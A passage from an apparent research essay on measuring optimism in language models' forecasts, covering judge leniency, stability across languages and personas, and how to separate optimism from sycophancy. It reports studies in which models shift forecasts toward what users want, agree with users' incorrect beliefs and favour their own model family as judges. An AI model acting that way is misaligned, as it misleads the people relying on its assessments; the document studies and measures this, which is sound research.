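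Huang checked whether the written decisions matched the models' views by comparing the decisions with ratings on a graded scale. In separate conversations, each model rated how acceptable the two courses were, using 24 combinations of number range, wording and direction. The median correlation between the written decisions and the ratings was 0.87.

That correlation is calculated across dilemmas within one model, so it shows that the text and the ratings rank the dilemmas similarly. Optimism also concerns how hopeful the assessments are overall. If a model's written assessments were all 15 points more hopeful than its numerical forecasts, the correlation would still be 1. Before using Huang's method to measure optimism, a researcher would also need to compare the averages of the two measures.

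Judging optimism would also be harder. Huang's judges had to recognise a choice between two named courses, while a judge of optimism has to decide whether "a decent chance, if the rent holds" means 50% or 65%. Near-perfect agreement on Huang's task is therefore weak evidence of agreement on optimism.

Hedging is also likely to cause more trouble here than in Huang's study, where both judges gave the same clear decision on 97.5% of responses, so the handling of the rest made little difference. Assessments of plans may avoid a prediction much more often. If a model writes 100 assessments, of which 50 predict success, 20 predict failure and 30 avoid the question, leaving out the 30 makes 71% of its predictions hopeful. If the model hedges mainly when it expects failure, the true figure could be as low as 50%. Researchers should therefore report how often each model hedges rather than just dropping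 those cases.

### Mistakes that judges make

A judge that reads forecasts can be lenient, reward cheerful wording or favour texts from its own model family. A simple formula shows how each error affects the result. Let f be the forecast that careful human readers would take from the text, t the tone score and w the number of points that the judge adds for each step of tone:

judge's forecast = f + leniency + w × t + own-family bonus

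A judge's leniency affects measurements of absolute optimism, but it cancels out of the difference between two models' scores when the same judge scores both. Tone doesn't cancel if one model writes more warmly than the other. If each point of tone shifts the score by 4 points (w = 4), two texts that both forecast 50% would score 58 at a tone of +2 and 46 at a tone of −1. That 12-point difference is more than three times the half-difference gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OptimismBench. The same judge would score the two bakery assessments at 38% and 71%, a gap of 33 points instead of the true 45.

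*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of a model rating generously. In the study, 155 Czech people filled in a personality questionnaire and wrote four letters each: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. A 2023 version of ChatGPT then rated the writers' personalities from the letters. Its ratings were more favourable than the writers' own questionnaire answers on all five traits, which Derner and colleagues call a positivity bias. The model is long out of date, and it rated people rather than plans. But the study shows why a model's ratings need to be compared with human ones, even when the model seems to understand the text.

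Researchers can measure w by rewriting only the greeting, compliments and closing line of an assessment, once warmly and once coldly. They keep every sentence that contains a risk, a probability or a recommendation, so the forecast stays the same and any difference between the judge's two scores comes from tone. If the warm version scores 58 and the cold one 46, and they are three steps apart in tone, w is 12 / 3 = 4 points per step.

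The opposite test keeps the tone fixed and changes the forecast, for example from 30% to 70%. The judge's score should rise by 40 points. A judge whose score rises by only 25 will understate the real differences between models by more than a third. Asking the judge to copy the sentence with the forecast before scoring may reduce both errors, and it lets a person check what the judge relied on.

To test for family preference, a researcher needs judges from at least two families. Suppose judge A gives texts from family A an average forecast of 62 and texts from family B an average of 55, a gap of 7 points. Judge B gives the same two sets of texts 58 and 57, a gap of 1 point. Real differences between the texts affect both gaps equally, and each judge's leniency cancels out when its two averages are subtracted. The 6-point difference between the gaps is therefore the sum of the two judges' preferences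 for their own families, unless the judges also react differently to tone.

In Huang's study, the two judges agreed on 99.9% of the texts written by GPT-5.5, which Huang treats as the GPT judge's own model, and on 99.2% of the others. This is reassuring about a judge's ability to record its own model's decisions, but neither choice in a moral dilemma makes the model that wrote the answer look better. A judge that rates the quality of an assessment has more room for favouritism than one that only records a decision.

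All three errors can be reduced by mixing anchors, which are assessments that several people have already coded, into the texts that the judge scores. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores estimates leniency. If the difference varies between texts with a standard deviation of 12 points, 100 anchors estimate the average to within about 2.4 points, and about 550 estimate it to within one point. The anchors should include texts from every model in the comparison, because an error that affects only one model's style would otherwise look like a difference in optimism. Researchers should also have the judge rescore the anchors during long projects, since Huang found that a model's behaviour drifted while its name stayed the same.

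People may be especially useful for scoring how strong a text's tone is. In *Comparing large Language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues found that models, particularly GPT-4, could match human coders on sentiment and political leaning, but concluded that human expertise was still essential for judging emotional intensity.

### Models assessing the future of AI

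*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compared language models' attitudes to advanced AI with people's. It used a questionnaire rather than free text. Seven models answered 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across many fields, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The news site PsyPost described the study in September in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026).

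| Respondent | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.78 |
| PPLX 70B | 3.55 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.52 |
| Bard | 3.32 |
| People, third sample | 3.09 |
| People, first sample | 3.07 |
| People, second sample | 2.75 |

The models averaged 3.77 and the three human samples averaged 2.97, just below the neutral midpoint of 3. Bojić and colleagues also give the scores as percentages of 5, which makes the human average 59.4%. Because the scale starts at 1, a neutral answer is 60%, so the percentage makes the human average look more favourable than it is.

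The results don't establish that the models expected better outcomes. Some questions were about AGI's likely effects, such as those on jobs, health care and climate change, but others were about how excited or comfortable the respondent felt, or whether they would use AGI products. A person can feel uneasy about a technology and still expect it to cure diseases. In Bojić and colleagues' examples, the higher number is the more favourable answer, so a model that tends to pick high numbers would also seem enthusiastic. Averaging the questions about effects separately from those about feelings would come closer to measuring optimism.

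The human comparison is also limited. The 337 participants came mostly from Serbia. Bojić and colleagues recruited two of the three samples through university networks and the third from a community of futurists. The models answered in English, while people took the survey in a Serbian translation. Bard scored only 0.23 points above the most favourable human sample, a smaller gap than the 0.34 between the highest and lowest human samples.

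Bojić and colleagues tested the models on three days around New Year 2024. PPLX 70B's total varied by 16 points (0.41 per question), about half the difference between GPT-4 and Bard. Llama 2's total varied by only 2 points. These tests are almost three years old, so the headline's claim about "your AI assistant" goes well beyond the evidence.

A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, covered in *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), asked US adults a question closer to a forecast, namely whether AI's impact over the next 20 years will be positive or negative. Novak (2026) reports in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* that 16% expected a positive impact on society. That percentage is not comparable with an average of 2.97 out of 5. But a researcher could ask models to write about AI's impact over the same 20 years and have a judge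 sort the replies into Pew's categories, including "equally positive and negative". The results would describe expected outcomes and could be compared with people's answers.

### Assessments of businesses and research papers

Duke University and the Federal Reserve regularly survey company finance chiefs (CFOs) on how optimistic they are about the economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 CFO answers given between 2002 and 2025, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the CFO of the same company on the same date and answer the same question. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 56.6 and the CFOs' averaged 60.1.

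The 3.5-point gap is GPT-5.4's error in predicting CFOs' stated optimism, so it doesn't show that the model is more pessimistic than a CFO. The model had to predict what a particular person had answered, often with up to 12 of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. A model that forecast a boom could still correctly predict a pessimistic executive's answer. Graham and colleagues make clear that they weren't testing forecasts of the economy. They found a similar match when GPT-5.4 predicted CFOs' optimism about their own firms, and a weaker one for CFOs' expected revenue growth, which is a forecast of a definite outcome.

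GPT-5.4's answers for CFOs with no earlier responses may reveal more about the model. Their spread was about 25% of the real CFOs' spread, compared with 90% when the model could see a CFO's earlier responses. Without those responses, it gave nearly the same score to every CFO in a given quarter. Comparing several models on these cases would show whether some predict more optimism among executives than other models do.

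Tone can also come from the prompt. In the conference poster *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that people's questions about their own futures leaned positive and that three models' replies matched the emotion of the prompt. Models should therefore get identical, neutrally worded descriptions of a plan, which also limits praise that merely follows the user's wishes. The poster measured emotion, not forecasts, so a cheerful reply in its data may still have contained a low estimate.

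Expecting a good outcome is different from giving a generous rating, and the difference matters just as much when models assess business ideas or review research papers. A model that gives every start-up pitch 8 out of 10 is a generous marker, but its scores don't show how many of the companies it expects to survive. A referee's score for a paper has the same problem, because it combines originality, clarity and importance. To measure optimism, researchers would need the model's review to include a prediction that can be checked, such as the probability that the company will still be trading in three years or that another team will reproduce the paper's main result. The predictions for 288 machine-learning ideas in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* can be checked, because a training run tested each idea. Asking the same models to write a referee's report on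 each idea would show whether the models that write the kindest reviews also expect the largest improvements.

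## Stability across prompts, languages and personas

One test can show that a model gives more hopeful estimates than other models, but researchers can call the difference a trait only if they find it again after changing the test. Meyer and colleagues make this a condition for describing a model at all, arguing that a profile driven by a trait recurs across items, framings and tasks. Tests of forecasts should also vary the language of the question and the role that the model plays.

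### Splitting the variation in scores

Suppose a researcher gives several models the same 60 plans. Every model judges every plan under every one of several personas, and the researcher calculates a half-difference from the paired questions each time. The scores will vary for many reasons. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological statistics, separates them by treating each score as a sum:

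score = overall average + model + persona + item + model-by-persona + model-by-item + persona-by-item + residual

The model term is the trait, or how far a model's average over all personas and plans is from the other models' average. The persona term is the shift a role causes in every model, such as higher estimates when a model plays a start-up coach. The item term accounts for some plans being better than others.

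If one model's estimates rise by 30 points when it plays a coach and another's don't change, that difference is part of the model-by-persona interaction. The model-by-item interaction covers cases where one model's estimates are unusually hopeful for bakeries but not for exams. The persona-by-item interaction covers cases where playing a coach raises every model's estimates for start-ups but not for diets. The residual is whatever remains, including random differences between two runs of the same question.

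Only some of these terms can change the order of the models. A persona that adds ten points to everyone's estimates leaves the ranking alone, as does an easy set of plans. The generalizability coefficient therefore compares the variance of the model term, V(model), with the variance of the terms that can reorder the models. With n personas and k items,

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model-by-persona)/n + V(model-by-item)/k + V(residual)/(n × k)]

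It ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between two such tests of the same models, each with its own personas and items.

Take invented variances of 20 for the model, 30 for model-by-persona, 30 for model-by-item and 20 for the residual. With one persona and 60 items, the coefficient is

20 / (20 + 30/1 + 30/60 + 20/60) = 20 / 50.83 = 0.39

With five personas, it is

20 / (20 + 30/5 + 30/60 + 20/300) = 20 / 26.57 = 0.75

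| Personas | Items | Scores per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 0.85 |

Having the models judge ten times as many plans barely raises the coefficient, because adding plans doesn't reduce the 30 points of model-by-persona variance in the denominator. Spreading the original 60 scores over five personas raises the coefficient to 0.69.

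A researcher who used only one persona couldn't separate the model term from the model-by-persona term, and so would see 20 + 30 = 50 points of variance between models and 50 points from everything else. The coefficient would appear to be 50 / (50 + 50/60) = 0.98, although the real one is 0.39.

### The same rank or the same level

Some users need the level of the estimates as well as the ranking. If a bank rejects any plan with less than a 60% chance of success, a persona that raises every model's estimates by ten percentage points would change its decisions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, uses a second measure for this, the dependability coefficient, which also counts variation that moves all scores up or down together.

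If personas in the invented example have a variance of 40 and items a variance of 30, with no persona-by-item variance, the dependability coefficient with five personas and 60 items is 20 / (26.57 + 40/5 + 30/60) = 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the ranking. With one persona, the dependability coefficient is 0.22. The models' ranking can therefore be fairly stable even when their levels are quite unstable.

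Both coefficients also depend on which conditions the researcher wants to generalize to. The theory treats the personas in the test as a sample of equally acceptable ones. A company that always runs its assistant as a cautious accountant should test the models in that persona rather than average over personas such as coaches and librarians. The model-by-persona variation is then part of what the company wants to measure.

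### What stayed stable in OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama ran the most extensive stability tests so far on anything resembling optimism, but nearly all were on Skew, which reflects response bias rather than valence tilt.

*Measuring Stable Optimism in Language Models* breaks down the variation in Skew across 16 models and 60 scenarios by source. The model accounted for 35.3%, the scenario for 24.2% and the topic for 3.7%. The remaining 36.8% mixes model-by-scenario variation with noise, because the analysis has one score for each pairing of model and scenario. In an appendix that uses a larger set of scores, the model accounted for 38.6% and the scenario for 20.0%.

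The model share of 35% describes single scenarios. If the shares are treated as variances, the coefficient for an average over 60 scenarios is 35.3 / (35.3 + 36.8/60) = 0.98, so another 60 scenarios of the same kind should put the models in almost the same order. However, the invented one-persona study also produced 0.98 when its real coefficient was 0.39. OptimismBench had no persona test, so its data can't show whether its real coefficient is near 0.98 or much lower.

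The topic scores also suggest that the lean doesn't come from a few odd scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative Skew in all six topics, from −5.7 to −11.6, and GPT-5.4-mini a positive one in all six, from +9.4 to +19.9. Of the six models with published topic scores, only Claude Haiku 4.5 changed sign, and only slightly, with −0.7 on academic life.

Cho and Koshiyama translated the scenarios and instructions and gave them to 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 points across models within a language, and 1.5 points across languages within a model. Cho and Koshiyama call the ratio of these figures, 4.7, a ratio of variances, but it is a ratio of standard deviations. The variance across models is about 22 times the variance across languages.

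The published table includes all 102 scores, enough to separate the sources of variance. About 93% of the variance is between models, less than 1% is between languages, and the other 6 to 7% is model-by-language variation and noise. Models' scores in one language should therefore correlate at about 0.93 with their scores in another. For comparison, people's total scores on the optimism questionnaire correlated at 0.61 over six years.

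Each of the 17 models had a Skew of the same sign in every language, but the rankings changed. Mistral Small tied for eighth in English (+9.6) and came first in Chinese (+20.1). Sonnet 4.6 was the steadiest, ranging from −7.7 to −9.1. Cho and Koshiyama do not attribute the differences to language itself, since a translation can also change how a scenario is framed.

They made several smaller checks on a few models:

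| Change | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer instructions | 2 | Sign of Skew unchanged |
| More random sampling of answers (temperature 1.0 instead of 0.7) | 4 | Skew moved by 0.8 points at most |
| Scenario about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger | 2 | Effect below 2 points |
| One encouraging or discouraging sentence added | 2 | Estimates moved by 20.5 and 25.8 points in total, sign of Skew unchanged |
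| Warning about optimism bias | 1 | Average estimate fell by 3.6 points |

Learning that a founder has ten years of experience in the industry ought to raise an estimate, so the large effect of the added sentence isn't a sign of instability. The difference between the models is more relevant. Sonnet 4.6's estimate changed by about five points more than GPT-5.4's.

GPT-5.4 was warned that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and was asked to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare the drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But Skew adds two answers together. If the answers to both questions fell by 3.6 points on average, Skew fell by 7.2, which is most of the original 10.0. And a model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates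 of success and raise its estimates of failure. That would reduce its tilt but leave its Skew unchanged, so a remaining Skew is not evidence that the model is still optimistic.

The same gap affects all of these results. A model that answered 63 for success and 47 for failure in English, and the reverse in Korean, would have a Skew of +10 in both languages, but its half-difference would be +8 in English and −8 in Korean.

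That example is extreme, and real tilts may be as stable as Skew. The published results don't settle this, because they don't give the answers for success and failure separately by language. One reason to expect tilt to be less stable is that the six models that can be rescored differed less in the half-difference than in response bias, with standard deviations of about 2.2 and 3.5 points. When models differ less, the same variation between languages changes their ranking more. The individual answers in Cho and Koshiyama's data would show how much.

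### Changes in wording

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about stability across prompts. It gave two personality questionnaires to thirteen small open-weight models, crossing five distinct personas with rewordings that preserved the meaning. There were five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols that label the answers.

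In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols affected the answers more than rephrasing the persona or the question. For a substantial share of items, the meaningless changes together explained more of the variation than the personas did. A researcher using only one version of the prompt would have attributed some of that variation to character.

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and percentage questions don't have the answer symbols that questionnaires do, so forecasts from leading models are probably less fragile. But OptimismBench's wording test covered two models and checked only whether the sign stayed the same. Two models could keep their signs under every wording and still swap places in the ranking. Researchers could treat wording the same way as personas, by using several versions of each prompt and adding a model-by-wording term to the sum.

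### A model's own judgments about words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, applied this kind of split on a far larger scale. They had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how positive, how concrete and how funny each word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings. Their formula has no persona term:

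rating = average + word + model + model-by-word + noise

The word term, which captures agreement among the models, explained 32.1% of the variance on average, and the model-by-word term explained 16.9%. Kriegmair and Wulff use the second term to measure individuality, meaning that a model rates particular words differently from the others, beyond any general habit of giving high or low numbers. When they simulated data without individuality, the analysis attributed at most 0.033% of the variance to it, so chance can't account for the 16.9%.

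A model's departures from the group on 13 scales predicted its departures on the remaining scale better than another model's did, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance. This is good evidence that models have stable differences of some kind.

Valence, the scale closest to optimism, had the smallest model-by-word share, 4.8%, so the models largely agreed about which words are pleasant. This low figure is compatible with stable optimism, because a model that rated every word slightly more positively than the others would differ from them in the model term, not the model-by-word term. Kriegmair and Wulff call differences in the model term bias and distinguish them from individuality.

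That label is fair on most scales, because a high average may only mean that the model tends to pick high numbers. It is less fair on the valence scale. The models rated how positive and how negative each word was in separate questions, and Kriegmair and Wulff subtracted one rating from the other. This cancels a general pull towards high numbers, as the half-difference does. A difference between models in average valence would therefore be closer to a tilt than to response bias, although it would concern words, not forecasts.

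Each scale also had only one prompt, and no model was assigned a persona. Any effect of the prompt's wording on a model's answers is therefore attributed to the model itself. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in a richer context or predict what models do elsewhere.

### Personas and values

Personas can have a larger effect than the choice of model. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) crossed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations answered questions from an online forum and judged each other's answers for kindness, with authorship hidden. Chang and colleagues attribute 79% of the variance in scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

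The calculation attributes the variance between the five models' averages to the model, and all remaining variance to the persona. The persona's 79% therefore includes the model-by-persona interaction and noise. Two invented panels show how much this matters. In each, models A, B and C estimate a bakery's chance of success under three personas.

| Persona | A, stable order | B, stable order | C, stable order | A, changing order | B, changing order | C, changing order |
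|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| None | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Coach | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 20 |

Chang and colleagues' method would attribute 20% of the variance to the model and 80% to the persona in both panels. In the stable panel, every model's level of optimism changes with the persona, but A is always the most optimistic. The persona does explain 80% of the variance there, and testing the models under any one persona ranks them correctly. In the changing panel, A is the least optimistic model when playing an accountant and the most optimistic when playing a coach. Separating the persona's own effect from the model-by-persona interaction in that panel attributes 9% of the variance to the persona and 71% to the interaction.

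The 21% is hard to interpret because even if the 25 scores were unrelated random numbers, differences between the five models' averages would account for 4/24 of the variance on average, or 17%. The evidence for a lasting disposition is strong if EigenBench's other 79% consists mostly of shifts that all the models share, and weak if it consists mostly of model-by-persona variation and noise. Separating the two would require only the 25 scores and a repeat of the test to estimate the noise.

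Kindness is also a value, and judges had to decide what counts as kind. An empathetic persona is an instruction to be kinder, so its effect on the score is unsurprising. That effect doesn't show whether the persona would change a model's estimate of a bakery's chance of survival.

### Personas and expected outcomes

No published study seems to have asked each of a broad set of models to play a range of personas and forecast good and bad outcomes that are still unresolved. The studies on finance chiefs and on the 2020 US election each used many personas but only one model.

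In the closest study, *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) looked for wishful thinking. They told four models the result of a simulation, for example that the average chance of drawing a blue ball was 50%, and then asked how likely that outcome was. They varied how much the person in the scenario wanted that outcome. The settings were an urn of coloured balls, a hurricane, a football match and a match of quidditch, the sport in Harry Potter. Some prompts gave no role, others asked the model to imagine being in the situation, and others assigned a character, such as Taylor, a 45-year-old living in Florida.

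This design separates tilt from response bias without using the word "not". The outcome and the stated odds are the same in both versions, and only the desirability of the outcome changes. Half the difference between the two answers is the tilt, and their average minus 50 is the response bias.

With no assigned role, the models repeated the stated 50%. Clear wishful thinking appeared in only two cases, both involving sport and an assigned character. In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella tested a larger set of models using only the urn. They told the models to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide them, and one version added that the character felt really hopeful. Three models then showed wishful thinking. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

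| Model | Setting | Wanted outcome | Unwanted outcome | Tilt | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Football | 66.5 | 40.0 | 13.3 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Quidditch | 62.5 | 33.0 | 14.8 | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Urn, emotional instructions | 65.7 | 35.5 | 15.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Urn, emotional instructions | 61.5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 3.7, extended thinking | Urn, emotional instructions | 52.5 | 45.0 | 3.8 | −1.3 |

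These effects are mostly tilt, with little response bias, and are several times as large as the gaps between models' half-differences on OptimismBench. Some models reacted strongly to a role and others hardly at all, which is evidence of a sizeable model-by-persona term, at least among models from early 2025. Ranking the models as football fans would therefore give a different order from ranking them with no role.

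These results don't establish how optimistic the models are by default. As in OptimismBench's control questions, the prompt contained the answer, so a model could copy it. In an open scenario such as the bakery, where the model has to form its own estimate, a persona might matter more, or the models might differ even without one.

Personas can also change how a model weighs evidence. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with eight political and demographic personas. With a persona, the models became up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed. Neither task involved a forecast, but if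 a persona affects which evidence a model accepts, asking for an objective estimate may not restore the estimate the model would have given without the persona.

### Long conversations

A model's role can also change without anyone assigning a new one. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models discuss 36 personal topics, such as friendship and regret. They gave the models psychological questionnaires, including the LOT-R, after the 12th, 24th and 36th topics. They tested nine models, all now old, and only three showed no significant change in optimism scores: Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Mixtral.

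On the questionnaires as a whole, larger models tended to drift more. Choi and colleagues think this is because the larger models invented personal histories during the conversation, such as an embarrassing audition for a school play, and then answered in line with them. Smaller models more often replied that they were AIs. Assigning a persona sometimes reduced the drift. GPT-4o's optimism score changed when it had no persona and when it played emotionally sensitive characters, but not when it played outgoing, goal-oriented ones.

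The tests show that the scores changed, but not that the changes were large. The published tables give test statistics instead of score points, and they don't show whether the models' ranking changed.

Past answers can have a similar effect even when the conversation isn't personal. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready to use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. Each question came either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier ones, 90% of which had the same answer. The earlier answers shifted later ones by about five percentage points towards the majority answer. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five, and mostly "no" answers had about one and a half times as much effect as mostly "yes" answers. About 7% of the replies were unreadable, and the effect would almost disappear if all of those had gone against the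 majority answer.

Answers shifted more than twice as much on questions where the model was undecided as on other questions. This is a concern for forecasts, because ambiguous plans are questions of that kind. A researcher who asked about 60 risky plans in one conversation might find the model's forecasts becoming more pessimistic simply because it had already predicted several failures. However, differences between models accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in the shifts, so a long conversation may distort the level of the estimates more than the order of the models. OptimismBench avoids the problem by asking each question separately.

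### A test that crosses models with personas

The missing study would need no more requests than OptimismBench, which uses 16 models × 60 scenarios × 2 questions × 5 runs = 9,600. Instead of running each question five times, a researcher could run it once under each of five personas. This would lose little precision, because averaging over 300 scores per model already removes most of the noise. With the invented variances, it would raise the coefficient from 0.39 to 0.75. For models that Cho and Koshiyama ran ten times, the same number of requests would cover ten personas and raise the coefficient to 0.85.

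The choice of personas matters more than the number of requests. A prompt that tells the model to be a hopeful coach mainly measures how well the model follows instructions. Most of the personas should be roles that imply no outlook, such as a librarian, a bus driver or a retired teacher. A coach and an accountant can be added to see how far estimates move. One condition should have no persona, since that is how many people use these models. The researcher would split the variance of the half-difference and of the response bias separately, and report both the models' ranking and their levels. Sixteen models are enough to reveal a large model-by-persona term, but the coefficient itself would have a wide margin of error.

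## Telling optimism apart from sycophancy, helpfulness and caution

A model could pass every stability test without being optimistic. Most people who ask about a plan hope that it will work, whichever language they write in and whether the model is playing a librarian or a bus driver. A model that tells them what they want to hear will give hopeful answers under all these conditions. A study that crosses models with personas would find a difference between this model and a blunter one that is consistent across personas, but it would reflect sycophancy rather than optimism.

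Optimism and sycophancy lead to different answers when the user wants a plan to fail, as a landlord who wants a bakery's premises back might, because only a sycophantic model then lowers its estimate of the plan's chances. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define a model as sycophantic if it would have answered the same question differently had the user taken the opposite stance.

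### How far users can move an answer

Nearly every model agrees more with a user who has stated a preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Each question asked whether one option was the better choice, and the models had to answer yes or no. Parikh asked about both options, so a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user first stated a preference, such as "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

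Small changes in phrasing had effects of a similar size. Models agreed 27 points more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?". Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?", so a researcher could call it resistant or sycophantic depending on the sentence. The results also depend on the neutral question. On average, "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?", but by only 1.4 points compared with a question that mentioned both cat names. Comparing users with opposite wishes, in otherwise identical sentences, is therefore safer than comparing one user with a neutral prompt.

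*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes a sycophancy test in which models estimate the probability of seven developments, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. Each model answered the bare question, then answered a user who worked in the field and believed in the development, and then one who worked in the field and doubted it. Phan and colleagues collected 100 replies to each prompt and measured each shift from the bare answer as a share of the room available in that direction. A model whose bare answer is 40% has 60 points of room above it and 40 below.

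Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts only 1–7% of the way to 100% for believers, but 22–34% of the way to 0% for sceptics. DeepSeek moved 46–51% of the way in both directions, which would turn an estimate of 40% into roughly 70% for a believer and 20% for a sceptic. Phan and colleagues picked questions on which earlier models' answers had moved both ways, so these figures show how far forecasts can move, not how far they usually do.

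The first three models' shifts may be lopsided because these models treat anyone who asks about a Mars landing as hoping for one, so learning that the user is a believer changes their answers little. This would matter for measuring optimism, because their answers to the bare question would already contain some sycophancy, even though the user has expressed no wish. Alternatively, the models may give more weight to a specialist's doubts than to a specialist's enthusiasm.

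A specialist's opinion is evidence, so a good forecaster might reasonably consider it. *BASIL* (2025) accounts for this by comparing three prompts: one with no opinion, one with an unnamed third party's opinion, and one in which the user holds that opinion. If a model gives probabilities of 40%, 46% and 51%, the first six-point increase could be a response to evidence, and the other five points are deference to the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) suggests that deference can be the larger effect. Its models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and no model's rate differed by more than 4.4 points between self-described beginners and self-described advanced users. A model that treated opinions as evidence should have agreed with the advanced users more often.

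Wishes are different from beliefs, since wanting a bakery to survive isn't evidence that it will. Phan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wishes in a second set of prompts, in which a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The user was thinking of investing in a company such as Google or Anthropic, a bet that would pay off only if the bubble didn't burst. They counted a lower estimate as sycophancy. But every model also lowered its estimate for a user who would profit from a crash, when a sycophantic model should have raised it.

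Some of the investor's effect must therefore come from something other than pleasing the user. Suppose an estimate falls by 10 points for the investor and by 4 for the user betting on a crash. Half the difference, 3 points, is sycophancy, and the remaining 7 are a reaction common to both kinds of bet. Testing only the investor would have made all 10 points look like sycophancy.

Users can also reveal their hopes by saying that a plan is theirs. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave more favourable feedback on work that users said was their own. Syco-Bench, a set of sycophancy tests used in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), measures how much a model favours the user's idea over another person's. A researcher could adapt this to forecasts by describing the same bakery as the user's in one prompt and as a rival's in another.

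A model's result on one sycophancy test poorly predicts its result on another. According to *PARROT* (2025), scores on Syco-Bench's separate tests correlate at less than 0.3. In attempts to reduce sycophancy reported in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the average positivity of one model's feedback ranged from 25% to 55% across settings, but even in the 25% setting, the model's advice followed the user's framing 93% of the time. A low score on an existing sycophancy benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model's forecasts are free of sycophancy, so researchers have to vary the user's wishes within the forecasting test itself.

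### The change of perspective in OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out sycophancy by changing who the scenario was about. The standard version described "a person" considering a plan. In the other two, the plan belonged to "you" or to a close friend asking for advice. The effect of these changes was less than 2 points, so they concluded that the bias was intrinsic to the models and not sycophantic.

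None of these versions includes what the user wants. In a prompt, "you" refers to the model, so the second version makes the plan the model's own and leaves the user out. The friend version comes closer, because people usually want their friends to succeed, but the friend is the model's, not the user's. The instruction to answer as an outside observer may also suppress the behaviour the test is meant to detect, and ordinary users rarely give such an instruction.

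Skew would also not detect a shift towards the good outcome, because the shift cancels out, as valence tilt does. Suppose a model gives a stranger's bakery a 50% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of closing, but gives a friend's bakery a kinder 65% and 35%. Skew is zero in both cases, even though the estimated chance of survival is 15 points higher for the friend.

The small effect suggests that the models' response bias doesn't depend much on who a scenario is about. To learn about sycophancy, Cho and Koshiyama could compare the half-differences for strangers and friends.

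### Crossing the question with the user's wish

A better design independently varies which outcome the question asks about and which outcome the user wants. For example, one user has invested in the bakery and another has bet on its failure. Each asks for the chance of success in one conversation and the chance of failure in another, which gives four answers.

Let s be sycophancy, the number of points the model moves its estimate towards the outcome the user wants. In the example, the true chance of success p is 40%, the valence tilt θ is 8 points, sycophancy s is 5 points and response bias b is 3 points.

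| Question | User wants success | User wants failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | p + θ + s + b = 56 | p + θ − s + b = 46 |
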